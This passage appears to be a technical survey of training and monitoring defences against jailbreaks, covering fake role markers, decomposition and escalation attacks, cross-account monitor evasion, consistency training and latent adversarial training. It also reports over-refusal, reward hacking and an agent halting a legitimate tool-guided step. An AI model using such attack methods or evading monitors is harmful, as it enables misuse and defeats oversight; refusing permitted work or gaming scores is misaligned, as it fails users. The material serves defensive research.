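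To separate layout from content, Edelman and colleagues asked the open model Qwen3.5-27B whether particular snippets came from a tool. They used two kinds of attack, one in which a tool result contained text that sounded like other speakers but had no markers, and one in which it contained fake markers. They fine-tuned one copy of the model against each kind and tested both copies on attacks that neither had seen. The table gives the share of correct answers.

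| Test | Original | Trained against imitated content | Trained against fake markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Imitated content | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Fake markers in Qwen's own format | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Fake markers in other formats | 0% | 36.2% | 100% |

Each copy scored 100% on unseen variants of the attack it had trained on, but almost none of this improvement carried over to the other kind. If the models had learned to use the genuine markers, both would have scored 100% on both attacks. Each had apparently learned to ignore one misleading cue while still relying on the other. The experiment tested the models' answers about authorship, and refusals might generalise differently.

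Edelman and colleagues use a small hand-built transformer to explain how this can happen. To find who wrote a message, it looks for a role label and scores each position partly by

label + real + η × fake.

Here "label" is 1 if the token is a user or tool label, "real" is 1 if a genuine marker comes just before it, and "fake" is 1 if an imitation does. The transformer reads the label at the highest-scoring position, or the latest one if several tie. With η = 0, imitations don't affect the score, and the transformer always identifies the true author. With η = 1, an imitation counts as much as a genuine marker. If the training data contain no imitations, "fake" is always 0 and every value of η gives the same predictions, so the data don't favour the safe value, η = 0. Small transformers showed the same problem in experiments. Training against misleading content made them rely more on markers,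 and fake markers then caused errors.

This may also be why imitation markers mattered in Ackerman and Panickssery's training data. Their model learned more than "refuse this layout", because the correct response to a transcript full of insults was a polite answer. But it may have learned only to stop copying bad behaviour from examples, not to identify who wrote them. A harder test would be a request from a content moderator who pastes in an abusive chat log and asks for a summary. The model should summarise the log without refusing or copying the abuse.

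Adding more kinds of misleading examples to the training data has limits. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (2025) reports that models trained to distinguish trusted system instructions from user text relied on shortcuts, such as the type of task and closeness to the start of the prompt. Developers can correct each shortcut with extra training data, but only after they discover it. The paper also reports substantial improvements from changing the numbers that encode each token's position, which makes the boundary between roles easier to detect.

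Even a reliable signal of who wrote each token may not change how a model responds. Ackerman and Panickssery tried adding a distinct vector to the activations of each speaker's tokens. In one experiment, the model learned to list only the tokens that carried the assistant's vector, with perfect accuracy. That skill did not transfer at all to resisting many-shot attacks. None of their vector methods reliably beat fine-tuning alone.

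Edelman and colleagues instead use authorship to detect attacks, since the software that runs a model always records who sent each message. They trained a probe to predict from the model's activations whether each token came from a tool. The training conversations were made of random tokens, so the probe needed no examples of attacks. If it classifies part of a tool result as written by someone else, the software can flag the message. The probe caught more than 99% of attacks that had succeeded against the model at least once in eight attempts, and it flagged no harmless messages in the test. A similar probe might catch a many-shot transcript inside a user's message, but not a prefilled answer, because the software records the assistant as its author.

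## Training against requests split into harmless-looking parts

A fake transcript gives the model all of the attacker's text, but with decomposition the attacker may never send all the parts of a request to the same model. The effect safety training can have then depends on whether the harmful aim is visible when the model answers.

### Three kinds of decomposition

In reassembly, the attacker breaks up the text of a request and tells the model how to put it back together, as in the word-swap attacks of Broomfield and colleagues. The model has every part in its context and must join them to answer, so it has everything it needs to recognise the harmful request. Developers can therefore treat reassembly like any other wrapper and train the model on examples of it paired with refusals.

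In escalation, the attacker starts with harmless questions and moves towards a harmful one over several turns, often building on the model's own replies. The first question doesn't reveal the attacker's goal, which is clear from the conversation by the time they ask the last one. Training can teach a model to notice this, but by then it will already have answered the earlier questions.

In the last kind of attack, the attacker asks separate innocent questions and combines the answers elsewhere. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) describes fraudsters who applied for remote jobs under false identities. They used language models to write cover letters and answer interview questions, as honest applicants do. A pattern may emerge if such questions come in one conversation, but if they come from different accounts, the model receives only an ordinary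 request each time.

### Safety training for long conversations

Models that refuse harmful requests made in a single message often comply when the requests are spread over several. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) cites a finding that human attackers succeeded more than 70% of the time over several turns, while single-turn attacks on the same defences succeeded less than 10% of the time. People can adapt to each reply, so the number of turns may not explain the whole gap.

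Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, tested whether training on single messages can help. Each training example was one harmful request with a safe answer to encourage and a harmful one to discourage. They compared the original model with a copy that other researchers had edited so that it no longer refused. For token j of the safe answer, they computed

r_j = log p_original − log p_edited, and G_j = r_j + λ × G_{j+1}.

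A large r_j marks a token typical of refusals. G_j adds credit for the tokens that follow, and tokens with a higher G_j tend to count more in training. Suppose λ = 0.9 and a two-token refusal has r₁ = 0.5 and r₂ = 2. Then G₂ = 2 and G₁ = 0.5 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.3. The first token ranks higher because G₁ includes credit for the second.

Li and colleagues trained five open models this way and attacked them with seven multi-turn methods. Their training gave the lowest ASR in all 35 combinations of model and attack, averaging 28.98% against 52.81% for earlier methods. The training data contained no multi-turn conversations, so developers can evidently get some protection against escalation without them, although more than a quarter of attacks still succeeded on average. Scores on two tests of knowledge and common sense fell by at most 1.23 points, but, like MT-Bench, those tests are poor evidence about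 over-refusal.

Li and colleagues also prove a bound on R, the expected number of unsafe answers in a conversation:

R ≤ [1 − ρ × (1 − e^(2ε − Δ))] × B + L.

B is the total probability that the original model would assign to unsafe tokens in the trained model's conversations. ρ is the share of that total from points in a conversation that match a training request in harmful intent. Δ measures how far training suppressed unsafe tokens on the training requests, ε measures how much the risk can differ between a request and the matching conversation, and L is any increase in risk elsewhere. With ρ = 0.8, Δ = 3 and ε = 0.5, the bracket is about 0.31. If ε rises to 1.5, the bracket is 1 and the bound no longer guarantees any reduction.

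R counts unsafe answers. When an attacker asks separate innocent questions, no answer is unsafe, so R can be zero while the attack succeeds.

Other researchers train on whole conversations. For *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (2025), people labelled dialogues by type and severity of harm, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote an explanation for each turn. *ShallowDefend* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to assess the user's intent at every turn and choose whether to comply or refuse before replying. One version can also redirect the user without refusing outright. *TRACE* (2026), unrelated to Li and colleagues' method of the same name, trains a model to look for cues across the dialogue and weigh two hypotheses about the user. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) reports a lower ASR when the training data covered the risky intermediate turns as well as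 the final harmful one.

Training on intermediate turns makes over-refusal more likely, because many of those turns look like ordinary questions. In tests by Chen and colleagues, one multi-turn training method roughly tripled over-refusal. A fair test for escalation would include conversations that start the same way as the attacks but end with a harmless question.

### The cost of refusing an innocent question

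Suppose 1,000,000 legitimate users and 100 attackers ask the same question. If the model refuses it, it turns away 10,000 legitimate users for every attacker. More training cannot improve that ratio if the model has only the question to go on and both groups use the same words.

Refusing may still be worthwhile if the attack would be catastrophic, or if the attacker needs something that few other people ask for. An attack usually fails if any necessary part is missing, so a developer can choose which part to refuse. If 100 attackers and only 2,000 legitimate users ask another necessary question, refusing it turns away 20 legitimate users per attacker.

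Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues measured how much attackers gain from splitting requests. They wrote 50 hard biosecurity questions that safety-trained models usually refused and weaker models usually got wrong. Asked directly, GPT-5 answered correctly 1.3% of the time. The best of four conventional jailbreaks, one of which used escalation, raised this to 18.7%. With their improved decomposition method, a weak model asked GPT-5 related sub-questions and used the replies to answer correctly 50.6% of the time. The questions were multiple-choice, so guessing accounts for some of that. Even so, the training that made GPT-5 much harder to jailbreak protected it far less against decomposition.

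GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of the sub-questions. Its safety training evidently led it to refuse many of the others, presumably because they still looked dangerous, but the answers it did give were enough for the attacker. Training it to refuse more sub-questions would also affect students and researchers who ask similar questions.

### Combining models that are safe on their own

An attacker can get different parts from different models. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) point out in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that many harmful tasks consist of a difficult but harmless part and an easy but harmful part. A capable model will do the difficult part, and a weaker model that seldom refuses can do the harmful part.

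In one experiment, Jones and colleagues tested whether models could write working code with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus never succeeded alone, and Llama 2 70B succeeded at most 3.3% of the time, even when allowed to do the task in two steps. Together the two models succeeded 43% of the time. Mistral 7B gained less, rising from 24% alone to 50% with Claude. GPT-4 graded the code, and no security experts checked it.

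Claude's contribution was ordinary, secure code. Correctly labelled training data would train a model to help with such a request, so even a perfectly trained model could contribute to the attack. Its developer could make it refuse ordinary programming requests or try to prevent the harmful step, but that step happens in another model, which someone else may control. Testing each model separately would miss the risk.

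### Monitors that read the whole sequence

A company can also leave the model unchanged and run a separate monitor over its conversations. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues first tried a monitor that reads one prompt at a time. They measured its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is chance. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.71 on jailbreaks and 0.60 on the parts of split requests. Fine-tuning it on a fifth of the prompts raised these scores to 0.89 and 0.76, but split requests remained harder to detect.

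Keeping a record of each user's 30 most suspicious prompts and having a model judge them together raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 for Llama 3 70B and from 0.76 to 0.79 for the fine-tuned Llama Guard. False positives still rose considerably when attackers mixed in many harmless questions.

In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi tested monitors on AI agents that use tools such as email. They built on DecomposedHarm, a collection of tasks split into parts, which Yueh-Han, Joshi and colleagues created in 2025 to study monitors that read requests in sequence. Each harmful task had 3 to 13 parts, and a language model simulated both the agent and its tools.

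The table shows results for a monitor based on Gemma 4 that was allowed to flag at most 10% of harmless conversations. A flag counts as well timed if it comes after the agent first commits to something harmful and no later than the step that completes the attacker's goal.

| What the monitor does | Harmful conversations flagged | Flagged at the right time |
|---|---|---|
| Reads only the agent's current message | 78.4% | 33.4% |
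| Reads everything and judges the combined intent | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| Reads everything and judges the agent's current action | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Picks out suspicious passages, then judges them | 93.2% | 49.5% |

Reading the whole conversation clearly helped with detection. Most badly timed flags came too early, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. The timing figures are somewhat optimistic because Pramod and colleagues chose the threshold that worked best on the test data. Choosing it in advance lowered the figures by about 12 percentage points on average.

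The monitors also made mistakes when the agent refused. With most of the underlying models, monitors that judged the agent's actions flagged 28% to 48% of conversations in which it turned down the first harmful step. Their flags seem to have depended partly on the subject of the conversation as well as on what the agent did.

*One Turn Too Late* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses the timing problem more directly. Its monitor reads the model's proposed answer and looks for the first turn where sending that answer would give the user enough to carry out the harmful aim. This lets earlier answers through, which is reasonable if they are useless without the missing part.

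A 10% false positive rate is far too high for a popular service. With the earlier example of 1,000,000 legitimate users and 100 attackers, a monitor that caught 95.6% of attackers would also flag 100,000 legitimate users, more than 1,000 for each attacker it caught. The false positive rate can also be higher on real traffic than on test data. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, set a jailbreak detector to flag 5% of prompts from a curated collection of harmless instructions. On harmless prompts from real users, it flagged between 12% and 27%, depending on the model.

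### Questions from separate accounts

A monitor that keeps a history for each user fails if the attacker uses several accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) found in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* that an ordinary monitor caught almost all cyberattacks split up within one conversation, but only about 20% of those spread across accounts.

Their alternative gives each request a suspicion score and groups it with similar requests from other users. Once a group has enough suspicious requests, a language model reads them together. With 100 harmless conversations per harmful one, the new monitor caught 65.8% of attacks while refusing something in 1.47% of harmless conversations. The ordinary monitor caught 55% at the same false positive rate. With ten harmless conversations per harmful one, the new monitor caught 81% to 87%, at false positive rates of 2.35%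 to 3.09%.

With a detection rate of 65.8% and a false positive rate of 1.47%, the monitor would catch about 66 of the 100 attackers in the running example and flag 14,700 legitimate users, or about 223 for each attacker caught. That is much better than 10,000, but the real ratio would probably be higher than 223, because the example has 10,000 legitimate users per attacker and detection was already getting worse between ten and 100 harmless conversations.

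*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses no account information. It trains a small model to place the parts of one harmful task close together, even when they concern different subjects. TwinGate blocks a request that lands near an earlier one. If the request closely repeats one it has already judged, it reuses that decision instead. It blocked at least one part of 76% of harmful tasks, with a false positive rate below 0.2%. Against attackers who knew its design and weights, the attack success rate was at most 18%.

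TwinGate did far worse in a later study by Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*. It either blocked no attacks or, at settings that spared harmless requests resembling the attacks, blocked 43% to 63% of unrelated traffic. The choice of harmless requests probably explains much of the difference. The original test took them mostly from general collections of instructions, so the subject alone could often separate them from attacks. The later study used 11,393 harmless requests for exactly the same pieces of code the attackers needed.

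They also prove that a monitor cannot always tell the two apart. Suppose three accounts each ask for one part of a harmful program. The accounts could belong to three strangers or to one attacker. The service receives identical requests in either case, so its monitor makes the same decisions. The proof also covers anything the service computes from those requests, including the model's activations and any updates to its weights, so safety training cannot reveal whether one attacker owns all three accounts.

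If attackers' and legitimate users' requests are indistinguishable and attackers do not retry, the lowest achievable ASR is

max(0, 1 − B / D),

where B is the expected number of legitimate requests refused and D is the number that the service would have to refuse to stop every attack. Refusing half of D therefore only halves the ASR. If attackers can keep retrying, the ASR approaches 100% at any fixed low rate of refusals.

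Sun, Zhao and colleagues tested ten policies, including no defence, on 91 programming tasks. They allowed each policy to refuse at most 1% of the matching harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. With the best policy within those limits, 97.6% of attacks still succeeded on the main test set. A monitor given exact information about what every request contributed could stop all the attacks, but only by refusing 22% of the matching harmless requests.

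The results were better when account information helped distinguish attackers from legitimate users. If legitimate requests came from long-standing, recognisable groups and attackers had to use new accounts, an ideal monitor could stop every attack on the first attempt while refusing about 0.8% of the matching harmless requests. If legitimate users also had new accounts, that refusal rate rose to 17.5%. Services could therefore gain more from verifying identities or making new accounts expensive than from further training, though both measures would reduce privacy and access. An attacker could also send each question to a different company, so that no company had the full record.

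## Training models to ignore the wrapper

To train a model against wrapped requests, developers usually have to supply the right response to each one. Often the model can already produce that response, because it refuses the same request without the wrapper. Consistency training uses the model's own answer to the unwrapped prompt as the training target for the wrapped one. The method doesn't suit attacks that split a task into innocent questions, because the model should answer each question when it is asked alone.

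### Copying the answer to the clean prompt

The simplest version is bias-augmented consistency training (BCT). Researchers first developed it to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whatever opinion the user states. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, applied it to jailbreaks. They send the model a clean prompt, save its answer y, and fine-tune the model to give the same answer to a wrapped version of the prompt. The loss is

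L_BCT = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | wrapped prompt, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

This is the ordinary refusal-training loss with a different source for the target y. Developers often reuse refusals that people or older models wrote. Irpan and colleagues argue that these become outdated, because the developer's policy may have changed since they were written or the older model may have written worse answers than the current one would. With BCT, the developer generates new targets with the current model.

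The loss is not specific to any format, but someone has to supply the training wrappers, so the choice of formats still matters.

### Matching activations

Irpan and colleagues also introduced activation consistency training (ACT), which compares what happens inside the model as it reads the two prompts. Let h(l, t) be the residual-stream activations after layer l at token t, and h₀(l, t) those of the original model. The loss is

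L_ACT = average over l and t of ‖h(l, t) on the wrapped prompt − h₀(l, t) on the clean prompt‖².

If a token's activations were (1, 2) on the clean prompt and (1, 5) on the wrapped one, the squared distance would be 0² + 3² = 9. Training holds the clean activations fixed, so only the wrapped prompt's activations change.

The wrapper's tokens have no counterparts in the clean prompt, so ACT uses only the matching suffix, the longest run of identical tokens at the end of both prompts. If a story comes before the request, the whole request can fall within this suffix, but its activations differ between the two prompts because they also reflect the story. Early attempts to train on all positions made the model's behaviour diverge. Text after the request shortens the suffix, sometimes to just the token that marks the end of the prompt. ACT still reduced attacks that add such text, though less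 effectively.

A test without any training suggested that matching activations could work. Irpan and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, multiple-choice questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. The model avoided the suggested answer 49% of the time. This rose to 86% when they replaced its activations on the prompt with those from the same question without the suggestion. Replacing the activations at a single layer gave only 65%, so ACT trains on all layers.

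### Results on Gemma and Gemini

For the jailbreak experiments, Irpan and colleagues wrapped HarmBench requests in role-plays, added prefixes and suffixes, or hid them in long lists of harmless requests. They kept only examples where the model refused the clean prompt and answered the wrapped one, which left 830 to 1,330 per model.

They tested the models on 1,068 wrapped requests from ClearHarm, a set of clearly harmful requests, and measured over-refusal on 105 of WildJailbreak's harmless wrapped prompts. The table shows each model's ASR on the ClearHarm requests and the share of the harmless prompts it answered.

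| Model | ASR, untrained | ASR, ACT | ASR, BCT | Harmless answered, untrained | Harmless answered, ACT | Harmless answered, BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.4% | 16.9% | 2.1% | 95.2% | 93.3% | 92.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.3% | 13.5% | 3.5% | 93.3% | 95.2% | 90.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 88.8% | 72.4% | 33.7% | 98.1% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 56.3% | 11.0% | 97.1% | 100% | 89.4% |
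| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.8% | 52.2% | 2.9% | 98.1% | 95.2% | 73.1% |

On WildguardTest, a set of 2,040 other jailbreak attempts, BCT cut the attack success rate from 39–56% to 8–20%. ACT cut Gemini's rate from 47.2% to 24.0%, a much larger drop than it achieved on ClearHarm.

The models already refused every training request in plain form, so more plain refusals would probably have taught them little. The tests mixed jailbreaks used in training with unseen ones, and Irpan and colleagues do not report the two separately, so the results are less informative about new formats.

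BCT made Gemini refuse about a quarter of the harmless wrapped prompts, partly because the researchers chose between training runs using a score that weighed safety and helpfulness equally. Some runs they didn't choose had less over-refusal but smaller safety gains. They also included no harmless prompts in the training, and expect that adding some would help.

Most of the protection seems to come from pairing wrapped prompts with refusals, whichever model writes them. When Gemini 2.5 Flash trained on refusals by the older Gemini 2.0 Flash, its ASR on ClearHarm was 11.2%, and it answered 87.5% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts. For Gemma 3 4B, training on an older model's refusals cut the ASR to 3.9%, compared with 33.7% for BCT, but increased over-refusal. Fresh answers from the model itself preserved slightly more general knowledge.

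BCT probably beat ACT on jailbreaks because it trains the model directly on what to say, which ACT doesn't. ACT also has little to train on when a wrapper ends with instructions. Irpan and colleagues suggest that a model trained with ACT recognises fewer harmful prompts but makes fewer mistakes about harmless ones. In sycophancy experiments on Gemma 3 4B, training with ACT barely reduced BCT's loss, and training with BCT moved the activations on the two prompts further apart, so the methods evidently change a model in different ways. Combining them on Gemini gave about the same results as BCT alone.

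Gemini tended to refuse outright after BCT, while after ACT it more often stayed in character and left out the dangerous information, which is closer to what a novelist would want.

### Scoring the model's own answers

BCT trains on a saved answer that is usually a refusal from its first word, so it doesn't directly teach the model what to do once it has started to comply. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by training "on-policy", meaning on answers that the current version of the model writes during training.

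The method uses two copies of the model. The student, which is the copy in training, receives the wrapped prompt and writes an answer y. The teacher, a frozen copy of the original, receives the clean prompt and calculates how probable each token of the student's answer would be. For token t, the difference is

δₜ = log p_student(yₜ | wrapped prompt, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) − log p_teacher(yₜ | clean prompt, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

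Suppose the student's first token is "Sure", which has a probability of 0.6 under the student and 0.01 under the teacher. The penalty is ln(0.6/0.01), or about 4.1, so training makes "Sure" less likely. If the only other possible token is "Sorry", its probability is 0.4 under the student and 0.99 under the teacher. The penalty for "Sorry" is ln(0.4/0.99), or about −0.9, so training makes "Sorry" more likely. The average penalty, weighted by the student's probabilities, is 0.6 × 4.1 − 0.4 × 0.9, or about 2.1. This average is the KL divergence from the student's distribution to the teacher's, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

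Han and colleagues trained three open models on 100 HarmBench requests in role-play wrappers from PAIR, then tested them on 100 other requests in the same format. With fixed prompts, BCT and the on-policy method both cut the attack success rate from 32–38% to 4% or less.

For a harder test, they used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker against each model. Each attacker trained on 15 of the test requests and then had 40 attempts at each of 83 others. An attack on a request counted as successful if any attempt worked.

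| Model | ASR, untrained | ASR, BCT | ASR, on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 95% | 16.9% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 12.0% | 1.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 0% | 0% |

The on-policy method blocked more than 99% of the requests on average. The paper's figures for BCT are inconsistent. The abstract says BCT blocked 87% of requests, but the introduction says the attacker succeeded on 87%. The attack success rates in the table average 9.6%, which means BCT blocked about 90%. The abstract is therefore roughly right, and the introduction misreports the defence rate as the attack success rate.

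The attacker could change its wording freely, but it learned from PAIR examples and may have stayed close to role-play. Han and colleagues did not test ciphers, machine-optimised suffixes or other families of jailbreak. Their results are good evidence that the training protects against unseen requests and adapted role-plays, but they don't show whether it protects against a jailbreak format that was absent from training.

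BCT's perfect score on gpt-oss-20b means little, because the training severely damaged the model. Its accuracy on a set of maths problems fell from 90.6% to 6.8%, compared with 88.4% after on-policy training. On-policy training also reduced Qwen3-8B's maths score from 80.8% to 59.2%, almost as much as BCT did. The share of prompts on which Qwen3-4B followed every instruction fell from 84.3% to 68.4% after on-policy training. Both drops are large, although the paper's title describes the degradation as "minimal".

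The comparison between the methods is not entirely fair, because BCT used one saved answer per prompt and a learning rate ten times as high, while the on-policy method drew three to eight new answers per prompt at every step. Those settings may have caused some of BCT's damage.

### Adding new attacks in every round

*Adversarial Self-Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2026) combines on-policy training with the adversarial training loop. Each round generates new attacks against the current student, collects the answers that a grader marks as harmful, and trains the student to match the teacher's token probabilities on those answers. The teacher receives the clean request, sometimes with an added instruction to refuse it. To limit other changes, the same loss keeps the student close to the initial model on ordinary conversations.

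They also prove that training on fixed answers can fail to teach a model to recover from a compliant opening. If the training loss never depends on what a model writes after a particular compliant opening, a model that always recovers from it and refuses can have exactly the same loss as one that never does. The proof treats the model's behaviour after each opening as independent. In a real network, the same weights determine behaviour after every opening, so training on refusals may still help after openings it did not cover.

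When Qwen2.5-14B was made to begin its answers with the opening tokens of 59 compliant answers, it refused or deflected more often after training with the new method than after an earlier form of adversarial training that uses prewritten refusals. This held for every length of opening tested. The new method also had a lower attack success rate on two models when the attacker could use the best of several attacks, but over-refusal remained a problem.

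### Training on one threat and testing on others

If consistency training taught a model to ignore irrelevant text in general, training against jailbreaks should also reduce sycophancy. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* tests this on Gemma 3 27B. It also adds two methods that resemble ACT. One matches the model's attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. The other, MLPCT, matches activations in the MLPs, the parts of each layer that process tokens one at a time.

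In the table, sycophancy is the effect of a user's wrong suggestion relative to the untrained model. Frustration is a score out of ten for how distressed the model's replies sound when a user keeps rejecting them. The last column shows how much more often the model complied when an attacker prefilled the start of its answer.

| Training | Sycophancy | ClearHarm ASR | Frustration | Added compliance from prefilling |
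|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 49% | 4.50 | 52 points |
| Sycophancy, with MLPCT | 0.04 | 47% | 5.91 | 34 points |
| Jailbreaks, with BCT | 0.42 | 51% | 0.81 | 34 points |
| Frustration, with BCT | 0.94 | 87% or 13% | 0.54 | 40 points |

In this model, BCT on jailbreaks cut sycophancy by more than half, which is more than BCT on sycophancy did. In the other direction, MLPCT on sycophancy left the jailbreak attack success rate almost unchanged and made the model sound more frustrated.

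It is unclear whether frustration training makes jailbreaks more or less successful, because the paper contradicts itself. In the main text, the attack success rate rises from 49% to 87%. The appendix presents the same numbers as refusal rates, which would mean that the attack success rate fell to about 13%. The appendix is more convincing because it compares six versions of the model in detail. It also reports that ordinary instruction training raised refusals to 65%, so any additional fine-tuning may account for part of the gain. ACT and the two related methods lowered refusals to 34–39%.

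BCT on jailbreaks did not lower the average ClearHarm ASR across five models, which was 35% before training and 36% after. Irpan and colleagues had found very different results, but the training here was smaller, with at most 175 requests per model, and the tests may also have differed. Irpan and colleagues put ClearHarm's requests in wrappers, whereas *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* describes no wrappers in its test. If the requests were plain, BCT had nothing to improve, since it only trains the model to copy its own behaviour on plain requests. Matching attention weights lowered the average to 27%, but raised Qwen3-4B's rate from 6% to 27%.

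The results for prefilled answers were much clearer. BCT cut the added compliance from 52 points to zero on Llama 3.1 8B and from 36 points to zero on Gemma 3 27B, while ACT left Llama at 50 points and raised Gemma to 80. Added compliance would also be zero if a model complied just as often without the prefilled text, so the researchers included examples of refusals in the training to prevent this.

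ACT cannot work against prefill attacks because a model's activations at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. A prefilled answer comes after the prompt, so the activations on the prompt are identical with and without it. The squared distance between them is zero, which provides no training signal. BCT compares the model's predictions over the prefilled text, where the attack has its effect. However, the missing signal does not explain why Gemma got worse.

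Some of the transfer is also doubtful because the untrained Gemma's baseline for prefilling differed between two tests. It scored 52 points in one and 36 in the other, which was designed for prefilled answers. The tests used different requests, but if 36 is the better baseline, the drop to 34 after jailbreak training is negligible.

In another experiment, the effect of training reversed when only the position of the wrapper changed. The researchers gave models biographical facts about people such as Hitler, which can lead a model to adopt the person's identity and opinions. When the facts came before the question, BCT on frustration raised the average safety score from 52.6 to 62.5 out of 100. When the facts came after the question, it lowered the score from 77.8 to 48.0. The model had evidently not learned to ignore this kind of text in general.

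### How the methods change the model

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* also compares how the four methods shift activations inside Gemma 3 4B on 300 questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. ACT and the two related methods shifted activations in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.75 at a middle layer, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. BCT's shift was unrelated to theirs at that layer and partly opposite at a later one.

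All four shifts acted through the residual stream. When the researchers removed the resulting change from a middle layer, almost all of the effect on the model's answers disappeared. Copying an ACT-trained model's residual activations at a single layer into the original model recovered 78% of the accuracy gain on questions that the original had answered wrongly and the trained model correctly. These experiments tested sycophancy, and BCT had little effect on sycophancy in this model, so they do not show how BCT stops jailbreaks.

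A separate experiment looked at jailbreaks in three untrained models. Harmful wrappers shifted attention from the request to the wrapper about as much when the model refused as when it complied, so a model can pay a lot of attention to a wrapper and still refuse.

### When the answer to the clean prompt is wrong

Consistency training copies the model's mistakes along with its correct answers. If a model answers a harmful request in plain form, BCT trains it to answer the wrapped version too. Irpan and colleagues avoided this by keeping only requests that the model refused, and Akhondzadeh and colleagues also excluded requests that the teacher answered. This keeps harmful answers out of the training data, but the model still needs ordinary refusal training on the excluded requests.

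Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, fine-tuned open models to misbehave in particular ways, applied consistency training, and measured the misbehaviour again. In models that already tended to confirm users' wrong answers, ACT raised the rate of such confirmations by 18.8 percentage points on average, with increases in 18 of 20 runs. BCT raised it by 10.0 points, though its results varied enough that this could be chance. Yet both methods cut reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, by about 50 points.

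Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training strengthens stable habits and weakens erratic ones. Sycophantic answers followed much the same template, while reward hacking took many forms. In models that had already been instruction-tuned, the average effect on sycophancy was close to zero, so the risk may be smaller for finished chat models.

The researchers also found that models' refusals weakened after consistency training. The average StrongREJECT score for harmful answers rose from 0.003 to 0.113 out of 1, with increases in 489 of 494 runs, although the training targeted other behaviour. They recommend retesting models against attacks after consistency training.

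### When the wrapper should change the answer

Even a correct answer to the clean prompt can be the wrong target for the wrapped one, as with the novelist's scene about a forger. In a similar example from Han and colleagues, the clean request is for a phishing script and the wrapped request is for a film scene in which a scammer tries to deceive a victim. Qwen3-8B writes the scene after BCT. After on-policy training, it refuses and suggests a more positive film, which the researchers present as the better result. The scene might contain dialogue that a real scammer could use, but a screenwriter could have sent the same prompt. Han and colleagues do not report how often the trained models refuse harmless role-play.

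In the persona experiments, Gemma 2 27B was given 32 biographical facts about a person. Before BCT, it took on the identity of harmless figures such as Ada Lovelace 97% of the time. After BCT on facts about Hitler alone, it took on none of the 44 identities in the test, harmful or harmless. The training transferred impressively to new people within one format, but it would frustrate a teacher who wanted the model to play Lovelace for a history class.

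Ignoring added text is easier to justify when it comes from a stranger. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions for an AI agent in material it reads, such as a web page. *SecOPD* (2026) applies on-policy training to this problem, with a teacher that receives the same material without the hidden instructions. But an agent may also need guidance from its tools to finish a task. *RAISED* (2026) describes a harmless task that the original model completed, but after training against prompt injection, the model stopped at a step that depended on a tool's guidance and handed it back to the user. Both earlier defences in that study caused this kind of failure.

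Harmless training examples should help if they resemble the attacks, as they did in the WildJailbreak experiments. Akhondzadeh and colleagues use ordinary conversations instead, which would not teach a model to distinguish a harmless story from a harmful one. In consistency training, the target for a harmless wrapped prompt should be a good answer to the whole prompt, because removing the wrapper may remove the story the user wants.

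## Training against perturbations inside the model

Developers who use consistency training have to choose which jailbreak formats to include. Perturbing the model's activations during training may avoid that choice. If stories, ciphers and rewordings all prevent refusals by pushing the model into similar internal states, developers could create those states directly and train the model to refuse in them. Latent adversarial training (LAT) is the main method of this kind.

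### How an attack on activations works

Suppose a model uses just two activations to decide whether to refuse. It multiplies them by the weights 3 and 4, adds the results to get a refusal score, and refuses if the score is above zero. A harmful request with activations (0, 1) scores 3 × 0 + 4 × 1 = 4, so the model refuses.

An attacker now adds a perturbation δ to the activations. The most damaging direction is opposite to the weight vector (3, 4). This vector has length 5, so each unit of perturbation in the opposite direction lowers the score by 5. A perturbation of length 0.5, (−0.3, −0.4), lowers the score from 4 to 1.5, and the model still refuses. A perturbation of length 1, (−0.6, −0.8), lowers it from 4 to −1, and the model complies.

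The model will refuse the harmful request under every perturbation of length 1 only if the request scores above 5. Training can raise the score by moving harmful requests further from harmless ones. It can also add 2 to every score, but then a harmless request that used to score −1 would score 1, and the model would refuse it. To prevent this, developers mix in harmless examples, as they do in refusal training.

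In a real model, the attack targets one or more layers. Let f be the part of the model up to the chosen layer and g the rest. For harmful requests x with refusals y, untargeted LAT solves

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(x) + δ), y) ].

This is the adversarial training objective with the attack moved from the prompt to the activations. ‖δ‖ is the length of the perturbation, and ε is its limit. Without a limit, the attack could erase all information about the request from the activations, so the model could not detect it.

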